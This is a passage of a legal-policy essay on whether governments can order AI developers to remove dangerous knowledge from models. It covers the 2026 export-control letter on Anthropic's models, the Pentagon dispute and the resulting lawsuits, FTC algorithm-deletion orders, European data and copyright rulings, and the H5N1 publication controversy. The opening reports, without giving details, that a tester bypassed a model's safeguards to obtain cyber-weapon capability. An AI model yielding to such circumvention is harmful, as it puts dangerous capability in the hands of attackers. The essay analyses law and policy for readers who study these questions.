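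A report that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards prompted the government to act. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the method. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said that the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that a tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government already knew of them and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, shared them.

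If Anthropic was right, the letter accomplished little, since the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The same day, another developer announced that it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Anthropic changed its safety classifier, the filter that screens for dangerous requests, and on June 30 Commerce withdrew the licence requirement.

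A classifier is a refusal safeguard, so Fable came back with its hacking knowledge intact. The government obtained the kind of fix that would not satisfy Order C, the letter to one company. The episode shows how quickly an agency can get a company to change a safeguard by cutting off a product. It is much weaker evidence that an agency could order a change to the weights, because Lutnick used a power over exports, not over product design. But an agency that can refuse a licence can ask for a lot in return for granting one.

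### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick's letter was of a type that exporters call an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously send freely. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Lutnick cited two provisions:

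- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.
- A section of the Export Administration Regulations that lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China.

The second provision was a poor match for a worldwide rule because it concerns particular countries, while Lutnick's requirement covered every foreign person, whatever their nationality or occupation. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but found no precedent for a licence requirement that broad. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

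A more basic doubt is whether an AI company exports anything when its model answers a question. That depends on whether officials regard the weights, access to the running model, or the answers as the export.

The weights are the easiest case, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The Biden administration put weights on the control list in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. But the weights stay on the company's servers when a customer uses Fable, so a control on weights would reach only Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that some of those employees might be needed to fix the flaw.

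Commerce had to argue that giving someone access to a model is also an export. When a user abroad sends a prompt, Anthropic's computers in effect do a job for that user and return the result. Commerce had advised exporters in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein read the bill as a sign that Commerce does not have this power yet. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt about existing law.

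To cover foreigners inside the United States, Commerce needed its "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's home country. In 2016 Commerce explained that a release must reveal the technology, that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily enough, and that potential access alone is not a release. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights, architecture or source code.

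The government's best reply is the risk of distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek copied its models' abilities this way, so it could hardly deny the risk. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from object code to source code, yet the deemed export rule excludes object code. Distillation also requires so many questions that it better justifies controlling bulk users than cutting off a single Canadian employee of an American firm.

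Rozenshtein raised the possibility that a dangerous answer is itself the export. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and controlled items include some tools for cyberattacks. A foreign user who reads an answer containing such information has received it, so the government could easily prove a release. However, Lutnick's letter imposed the requirement on the two models and did not identify any answers or any controlled item the models would help someone build.

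This last theory is Commerce's best argument under the export rules, and it comes closest to a removal order because its target is dangerous knowledge. It is also the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. If a model's answers are speech, the rule would be content-based, and it would require a licence for technical information, as the encryption rules challenged in *Bernstein* did.

### Published and informational material

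Export law itself gives some protection to the free exchange of information. The Export Administration Regulations do not apply to software that has been widely disseminated, and the Harvard Law Review essay calls this exemption a plausible way out for Anthropic. But the company had sold access to Fable while keeping the model itself secret, so it could not easily argue both that users never receive the model and that it has published the model. A developer that posts its weights online transfers the whole model with every download, but it could more easily claim the exemption because anyone may have the model. The exemption would thus give the most protection to open-weight models, which officials cannot recall.

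A second exemption, the Berman Amendment, is part of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, on which the Treasury Department bases many of its sanctions. The Treasury already uses sanctions to bar certain cloud services to Russia, so this law would cover remote access to a model more naturally than export controls do. But the amendment prohibits controls on "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers look a lot like information. The export statute has no such limit, but under it Commerce would have to show a release, so the government would have a serious problem under either law.

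Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority and that Fable and its answers were informational materials. The exemption for such materials is in the sanctions law, which Commerce had not relied on, so Legion would have had to explain why the exemption applied. Legion had a better basis for suing than most listeners because it had paid for the model and lost access to it.

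Legion dropped the suit once access returned, so no court ruled on whether answering a prompt is an export or on any of the exemptions. The licence requirement had lasted 18 days. An agency that can impose a restriction by letter and lift it before a judge rules may never have to defend it. The *Freedman* safeguards were meant to prevent much the same danger in film licensing.

### The Pentagon blacklisting

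Some observers suspected that the June letter continued an earlier dispute. Pete Hegseth, head of the Defense Department (now called the Department of War), had ordered Anthropic's removal in February, and he celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to have "kicked" the company out of its building.

The military and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their contracts forbade them to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can choose and attack a target without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for AI's surveillance capabilities.

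On February 24 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created in 2010 for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

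Officials came closest to ordering a change in the product when they threatened to use the Defense Production Act. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so no judge has decided whether the Act would let him rewrite a company's terms, let alone a model's weights. The two disputed limits were contract clauses, not part of the weights, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

### Retaliation or a contract dispute

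Anthropic sued in San Francisco on March 9 and won a preliminary injunction on March 26. On August 27, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted the company summary judgment, meaning that the undisputed facts entitled it to win without a trial. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech, that Anthropic had been entitled to a hearing before the ban, and that the designation violated the 2010 statute.

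A retaliation claim in that court requires that the plaintiff engaged in protected speech, that the government did something that would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial motive for doing so. The government argued that a dispute over contract terms was not speech. Lin replied that Amodei had joined a public debate about military AI, which is at the centre of what the First Amendment protects.

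Lin relied on the officials' own words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had denounced the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and an internal memo listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Lin also found the government's conduct hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, because on March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his deputies wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

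Lin's ruling protects Amodei's statements about Claude but does not decide whether Claude's own output is protected. She expressly declined to decide whether the government had also discriminated by content or viewpoint. A developer could cite the ruling if officials punished it for publicly criticizing a removal order, but her reasoning would not excuse the developer from complying with the order.

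The Pentagon had also excluded Claude under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, that court refused to suspend the exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war. Judge Warren compared risks in much the same way before he banned the hydrogen bomb article.

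On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal connection between the speech and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes his timeline, in which the department gave Anthropic a $200 million contract even though the company had argued for limits on AI since its founding. The department acted only when Anthropic refused a term that the department considered essential. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she concluded that the statute did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not reach the First Amendment question.

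Katsas gives a good explanation of why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but his timeline does less to explain why the president banned it from civilian agencies or why Hegseth forbade contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated work. Lin was considering those wider measures, and she accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked. The two judges still disagree about why the Pentagon acted. This matters for removal orders because, on Katsas's view, officials who punish a developer for refusing a demand have not retaliated against its speech, even if it also criticised the demand in public.

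The government appealed Lin's March injunction, but the Ninth Circuit paused that appeal until the Washington court ruled. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, arguing that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not yet decided on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree, noting that the full court had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

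### Safeguards as a defect

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas treated the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as part of the risk. His examples of tasks the company has disabled include making biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. He noted that the restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin describes one such case from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic then worked with the agency to give it suitable access.

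A government that wants dangerous knowledge removed from public models is therefore likely to want to keep it in its own. A removal order would need an exception for public health and defence agencies, and a vaccine laboratory could argue that it should qualify too.

Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not dispute before Judge Lin, that it cannot see, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the Pentagon has installed it. It also cannot patch the model like ordinary software, so it has to train a new one, which the Pentagon must then test and approve. This evidence would also matter in a case about removal, because an order addressed only to the developer would leave installed copies unchanged.

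## Orders that already make companies delete data or models

Users lost access to two models after the Commerce Department's June letter, but Anthropic kept the weights. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has made companies destroy their models. European data regulators have the power to do the same, and a German court has treated song lyrics inside a model's weights as illegal copies. A government defending a removal order would cite all this to show that such orders are ordinary. But these orders respond to a wrong that a company did to particular people by taking or using their material, which largely explains why free speech has hardly come up.

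### Four FTC orders

In 2014 the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica paid for an app that asked Facebook users to take a survey and share their profiles. Half of the participants initially refused to share their profiles, so the app's makers added a promise not to download names "or any other identifiable information". The app collected users' Facebook IDs anyway, along with the profiles of 50 to 65 million of their friends, who had never used it. Aleksandr Kogan, the researcher who ran the app, trained an algorithm on the survey answers to predict people's personalities from the pages they had liked.

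In November 2019, Commissioner Noah Phillips found in the *Opinion of the Commission* that the false promise was deceptive under the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC's *Final Order* gave Cambridge Analytica ten days to destroy the data and any work product derived even in part from it, "including any algorithms or equations". Phillips described this requirement but did not defend it, because nobody had challenged it. The firm was bankrupt and never answered the complaint, while Kogan and the firm's former chief executive settled. The order also came late. Kogan and an affiliate of the firm had told Facebook they had deleted the data, but other people still held it or models built on it.

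Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. In the Federal Register's *Everalbum, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2021), the FTC alleged that the company told users it would not apply face recognition unless they switched the feature on, but that in most places it was on by default until April 2019. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but kept them, and that it used faces from users' photos to develop technology it sold to businesses under another name.

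The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, the face data it had created without consent, and every model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" from users' images. Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He called this a course correction, because the FTC had earlier let Google, YouTube and Facebook keep technology in similar cases. Read literally, the words "in part" would require deleting a model trained on a million properly obtained photos and one improper one. Deleting the whole model makes sense as a way to stop companies profiting from deception, but it would be a crude way to remove one piece of knowledge.

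In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled charges under a children's privacy rule over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The rule requires apps to get parents' consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. The FTC announced that WW had agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it. A federal court approved the order.

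The pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed in December 2023 not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC said the company's system had falsely matched people with suspected shoplifters thousands of times, and that employees had followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any algorithms built on them, and tell outside firms to do the same. This case is closer to a removal order than the other three because the FTC objected mainly to what the system did to people, and less to how the company got the pictures. But the FTC was still responding to harm that it said had already happened.

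None of the four cases led to a court ruling on whether the FTC may order a company to destroy a model. A company that challenged such an order could cite *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), in which the Supreme Court refused to read a power to recover consumers' money into another part of the FTC Act. The company could argue that Congress never mentioned destroying algorithms either.

### The FTC's retreat

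The FTC has since become reluctant to order deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reported that in March Commissioner Mark Meador counted deletion among "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule out any option. The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas over user photos that OkCupid had passed to an AI company, Clarifai, in 2014. Neither that settlement nor a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data required deletion.

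Clarifai nevertheless deleted three million OkCupid photos and the facial-recognition models it had trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reported that the FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Political pressure probably contributed to the decision, since some Democrats had complained that the settlement was too weak, and Clarifai reported the deletion to Representative Lori Trahan's office as well as to the FTC.

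The FTC also withdrew an order that looked more like a removal order. Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could draft customer reviews. The company posted no reviews itself, but the FTC charged in 2024 that the tool gave other people the means to deceive. Rytr settled, and the order barred it from offering any AI service capable of generating reviews, as the law firm Parker Poe (2025) explained. Because this restricted what the product could write, customers couldn't use it for honest reviews either.

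In December 2025 the FTC set the Rytr order aside. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the agency concluded that its complaint had not met the requirements of the FTC Act and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The decision is a bad sign for removal orders, even though it did not rest on the First Amendment, because the agency abandoned an order based on a tool's capabilities after finding it legally unfounded.

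### Personal data inside a model

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that a company erase their personal data. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression. Bogen and colleagues write that machine-learning researchers often take the right to cover trained models as well as training data, although this is still in dispute. They think that deleting a whole model at one person's request would be an extreme reading, since the model also learned from thousands of other people's data. Much of the early research on unlearning was an attempt to avoid retraining the model for each request, since thousands of people might make one.

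In 2024 the Irish privacy regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data still holds that data. The Board replied in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that regulators must decide case by case. Personal information may remain "absorbed" in the weights, even though they contain no readable records. A model counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR, only if its developer shows that there is an insignificant risk of anyone extracting the data of people in the training set or obtaining it, even by accident, by querying the model. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice from recordings cannot count as anonymous.

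The EDPB also said that if a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator may fine the developer, temporarily limit the processing, or order the developer to erase the offending part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, the regulator may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model. Any such order must be proportionate. The regulator may consider how serious the breach was, how much data was involved, whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible, and whether retraining would fix the problem. The FTC's "in whole or in part" wording and Order C's 14-day deadline don't allow for these considerations.

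A developer can also avoid the GDPR's limits on running a model by making the model anonymous. The regulator may still act against the unlawful training, but the GDPR no longer applies to running the model if no personal data is involved. The GDPR is therefore no basis for ordering a developer to remove weapons knowledge, because it does not cover a model that contains a great deal of virology but nothing about any identifiable person.

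### Copyright and memorised text

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken", according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. On November 11, 2025, a regional court in Munich found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics and that this was copying. It did not matter to the court that the weights store probabilities and not plain text, because the lyrics could be retrieved, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. German law allows some copying for text and data mining, but Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court applied this exception to assembling the training data and not to training the model itself.

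The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It also held the company liable for damages, with the amount still to be decided. This ruling comes closer than any other on deletion to specifying what a developer's weights may not contain. However, OpenAI could comply by buying a licence, and the order concerns nine texts that can be listed exactly.

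OpenAI's appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de. On July 31 the same Munich court largely sided with GEMA against Suno, which makes an AI music generator, over six songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5". Suno denied copying them directly but admitted using "Forever Young" during development. The ruling bars Suno from reproducing the songs or training on them without permission and requires it to pay damages, according to *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026). That judgment is not final either.

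The US government could use the Munich court's reasoning to argue that if weights can contain lyrics, they can presumably also contain instructions for making a pathogen, which a developer could be ordered to remove. But the government would then find it harder to use Rozenshtein's argument that weights are not speech, which depends on treating them as a mere machine part.

Anthropic agreed to a more limited deletion in a settlement with American authors. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge held in June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded and the copies it had made from them, but it did not have to destroy any model. US copyright law lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies, and in its 2023 suit against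 OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times asked for the destruction of models that incorporate its articles.

Even an order like that would target the newspaper's wording. Copyright does not protect facts, ideas or methods, so a court could make a developer remove the text of a virology paper but not the knowledge in it. The Supreme Court relied partly on this limit in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), when it declined to apply heightened First Amendment review to an extension of copyright terms.

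### Why free speech has hardly come up

No judge had to consider the First Amendment in the FTC cases because the companies either settled or failed to appear. A company accused of misusing children's data has little to gain from a long public fight over its right to keep the algorithm.

The companies would probably have lost a First Amendment challenge to these orders. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two Minnesota newspapers had promised a campaign adviser anonymity and then printed his name, and he lost his job. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not stop him from suing, because the law on broken promises applies to everyone, not only the press. Everalbum also broke its promises, and the case against it did not depend on what its users' photos showed.

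A useful test is whether the company could lawfully have built the same model. Everalbum could have built equally good face recognition from the photos of people who agreed, and WW could have asked parents for permission. The virologist who wrote the paper on transmissible viruses may have wanted it to be widely read, but permission would not help a developer under the three specimen orders, because the government objects to the knowledge in the model, however the developer obtained it.

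A government might try to close this gap by making it unlawful to train on listed documents and then demanding the destruction of any model trained on them. But the only violation would then be using documents with forbidden content, and a court would still ask the government to justify forbidding that content. *Sorrell*, the case about pharmacy records, shows that the Supreme Court can treat limits on the use of data as limits on speech.

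The law is less clear on stolen or leaked documents. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), a radio host broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a teachers' pay dispute. The Supreme Court protected the broadcast because the host had taken no part in the recording and the subject was of public concern. A developer that found a leaked weapons paper online could cite the case, though a judge might doubt that the public needs the technical details.

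The deletion orders would be a better precedent for data that was never public, such as the pathogen data that the proposed "biosecurity data levels" would restrict. If a developer accepted conditions to get the data and then broke them by training a general-purpose model on it, the government could demand that the developer destroy the model, for much the same reason as in *Everalbum*. It could also cite *Snepp v. United States* (1980), in which the Supreme Court took a former CIA officer's book profits because he had published without the review he had agreed to, even though the government did not claim that the book revealed classified information. This approach would cover only data a developer received under an agreement, not published research.

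## Technical secrecy and free expression in Europe and the United Kingdom

In Europe, a developer challenging a removal order would rely on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas. The Convention binds 46 states, including the United Kingdom and every member of the European Union. People who have exhausted their appeals at home can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. European judges spend less effort than American judges deciding whether something counts as speech or which level of scrutiny applies, and mostly ask whether a restriction goes further than its purpose requires.

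### Limits that Article 10 allows

A government that restricts expression must show three things:

- The restriction is "prescribed by law". People must be able to find the law and foresee, to a reasonable degree, how officials will apply it.
- It pursues an aim that Article 10 lists, such as national security, public safety, the prevention of crime or the protection of health.
- It is "necessary in a democratic society". There must be a pressing social need, the restriction must be proportionate, and the government's reasons must be relevant and sufficient. National authorities have some latitude in judging the need.

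An order to remove methods for making pathogens from a model would clearly pursue an aim listed in Article 10(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights, so any dispute would be about the order's legal basis and proportionality.

Courts in Europe and the United Kingdom are less hostile to prior restraints than American courts. In *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights wrote that Article 10 does not expressly prohibit them, but that their dangers "call for the most careful scrutiny". Peter Wright, a retired officer of the British security service MI5, had written a memoir, *Spycatcher*, and planned to publish it in Australia. After the two newspapers printed some of his allegations in June 1986, an English judge barred them from publishing any more material from him until a trial. The book went on sale in the United States in July 1987,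 and Britons could import it freely, but the ban on the newspapers lasted until October 1988.

By 14 votes to 10, the judges in Strasbourg accepted the ban for the first year, before the American publication. Nobody yet knew exactly what the manuscript contained, and they thought that details which looked unimportant one by one might add up to something damaging. The US government had made a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb article. For the period after July 30, 1987, the judges unanimously found a violation, because the information was no longer secret and the government was mainly defending the security service's efficiency and reputation.

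The ban would have been much harder to obtain in the United States, where the Supreme Court had rejected the government's case on the Pentagon Papers within days. Judge De Meyer, joined by four colleagues, thought the Strasbourg court should have been equally strict, and wrote that a democracy should not allow such restraints in peacetime.

The *Spycatcher* ruling would weaken Order A, the rule on training data, wherever the government listed documents that anyone can already read. But the government would have a better reply than Britain had. Britain wanted to keep a secret, which was no longer possible once the secret was out. A government that wants to prevent an epidemic still has that aim after a paper appears, and could argue that a model makes the paper far easier to use. It would need evidence, because the court ruled against Britain's ban even though it accepted that importing a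 few copies of a book differs from printing its contents in a newspaper.

A removal order could also fail for lack of a proper legal basis. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), a Turkish court had ordered one website blocked for allegedly insulting the memory of Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. The telecommunications authority said that the only technical way to do this was to block all of Google Sites, the service that hosted it. Yıldırım lost access to his own, unrelated site. The Strasbourg court found a violation of Article 10 because Turkish law did not authorise blocking the whole service, as the European Audiovisual Observatory summarised. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Turkish block on Google site breached Article 10 rights, rules Strasbourg* (2013), the court required a precise framework that limits prior restraints and lets judges guard against abuse.

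Order C, the letter to one company, would probably fail that test because it cites only unspecified "national security authorities". The Turkish case is also relevant to unlearning. An official who orders the removal of one pathogen's details, knowing that the available method will damage the model's general knowledge of virology, is acting much like an authority that blocks thousands of websites to reach one.

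### The American request over the bird flu papers

Neither Strasbourg case was about scientific knowledge. The best European example is a dispute over H5N1 bird flu research, which the Dutch and American governments handled differently.

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had altered H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory system resembles that of humans. H5N1 rarely infects people, but Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and Eu Export Regulations*, puts the death rate among confirmed cases at about 53%, but notes that the true rate is probably much lower. Fouchier wanted to publish in the American journal *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had a similar paper for *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for both projects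 and asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review the papers.

In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government agreed and, according to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), sent the authors and editors "non-binding recommendations" and began working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need.

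The editors did not want to cut the papers unless that secure channel existed. *Science*'s editor, Bruce Alberts, said that many flu researchers needed the details to protect the public. Export law made the problem worse. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis*, a paper about a later controversy over horsepox, explains that US export controls cover research information that is not openly published. Leaving out the methods would therefore have made it illegal to discuss them without a licence with most foreign scientists, including those in countries where the virus was circulating.

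In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication, and in March the NSABB reconsidered after reading revised manuscripts, questioning the authors and hearing a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data and methods after some clarifications. The majority thought the data were "not immediately enabling", because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought withholding the work might damage international cooperation on flu surveillance. The minority called Fouchier's data "immediately and directly enabling" and doubted that existing surveillance was good enough to make use of them. The government accepted the majority's advice in April.

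This record is a problem for anyone who wants to list forbidden documents. Order A would let the Secretary of Commerce list a document that gives "specific and practical help" in making a weapon. In this case, 18 specialists with access to the authors and to secret intelligence disagreed about whether one paper gave such help, and the board as a whole changed its recommendation in about three months. Article 10 gives national authorities some latitude in disagreements like this one, but a court would still ask why officials had preferred one group of experts to the other.

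### The Dutch licence

Fouchier still could not publish, because the Dutch government required him to get an export licence first. Under the EU's regulation on dual-use items, then Regulation 428/2009, anyone who sends a listed item out of the Union needs permission. The list includes dangerous viruses, such as highly pathogenic bird flu, and the "technology" for developing or producing them, meaning the specific information needed to do so. In a letter to the lower house of parliament, the government argued that Fouchier's manuscript contained such information, so he needed a licence to submit it to a journal in the United States. No European government had applied the rules to a scientific paper before.

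Fouchier said in mid-April that he would submit the paper without a licence, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). He would have risked up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. In NPR's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), he had explained that the Dutch government was insisting on control while the manuscript was still in Rotterdam because *Science* would have a First Amendment right to publish the paper as soon as he formally submitted it. Governments that want to restrict a model's weights have the same problem, since they have little control once a copy reaches a country with stronger speech protections.

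After a closed meeting of officials and experts in The Hague, Fouchier applied for the licence under protest. State secretary Bleker granted it on April 27 and told parliament that he had taken the NSABB's advice and the American decision into account (Bleker 2012, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2 and *Science* published Fouchier's on June 22, so the licence dispute probably delayed Fouchier's paper by a few weeks.

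Under the regulation, the Dutch government could only refuse a licence or allow publication in full. Enemark argues that both choices were bad, because officials could not be confident either that publication was safe or that censorship was justified. He proposes a third option, a licence to send the complete findings to named scientists who need them. Li and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for AI models. Since Article 10 requires proportionality, a European court could ask why a government had not chosen such an arrangement. A weakness of the proposal is that somebody has to decide who gets on the list, and young researchers in poor countries are the most likely to be left off.

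### Basic research and public information

Erasmus Medical Center went to court over whether Fouchier had needed a licence at all. The regulation exempts two kinds of technical information:

- Information "in the public domain", which means that it is available without restrictions on passing it on.
- "Basic scientific research", which means work that researchers undertake mainly to learn how something works, without aiming primarily at a specific practical goal.

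Fouchier's side claimed both exemptions, arguing that his methods were already in the literature and that he had used them to learn how flu viruses adapt to mammals. The district court in Haarlem rejected both claims on September 20, 2013. It read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation exists to stop the spread of weapons. The judges thought Fouchier had gone beyond known methods by selecting particular genetic changes and describing them in detail, and they took *Science*'s interest in the paper as a sign that it was new. They also considered making a virus that spreads through the air a practical goal, and said that researchers cannot decide for themselves whether their work is basic research.

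The ruling on basic research is hard to apply to other cases, since almost any experiment has a practical goal if described closely enough. Testing whether a virus can do something usually means making it do that. But Fouchier had weakened his own case. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch expert on biosecurity, recalled in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that Fouchier sometimes called the work fundamental and at other times said it aimed at preventing bird flu or finding vaccines.

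In mid-2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding who was right. It found that the Haarlem judges should not have heard the case, because Fouchier had received his licence and so had suffered no harm that a court could remedy. Van der Bruggen told Arms Control Law that most people thought researchers still needed a licence, and that anyone who wanted to challenge the requirement would have to go to court before applying. Few scientists would delay a paper for years to do that. The appeal decision thus lets a government avoid defending a licence requirement in court by granting every application. The Commerce Department similarly avoided a ruling when it withdrew its licence requirement for Fable 5.

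The European Society for Virology (2015) complained that it was still unclear whether Fouchier could have published in a European journal without an export licence. The society estimated that Dutch scientists alone publish about 100 papers a year on listed microbes, which would be a heavy load for an export office.

The EU replaced the regulation in 2021 but kept both exemptions. They would probably prevent a government from using export law to make a developer filter published papers out of its training data, since those papers are in the public domain. The Haarlem court's reasoning leaves more room to control what a model produces. If a known method can yield new, controlled information when a skilled person selects the right steps, then so can a model that combines public papers. A government could also demand a licence before a developer posts its weights online, as the Dutch government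 did before publication, but it would first have to show that the weights contain information specific enough to count as "technology" for a listed item. Even then, a developer that served only customers inside the Union could keep the knowledge in its model, because export law governs sending it abroad.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals more directly with what models can do. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The developer must test the model, including by trying to defeat its safeguards, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act's preamble mentions the danger that models will make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but no provision specifies knowledge that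 a model must not have.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives more detail. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this some other way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The safety and security chapter commits signatories to assess, among other things, whether a model would significantly help someone carry out a weapons attack or a cyberattack. They must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds that limit.

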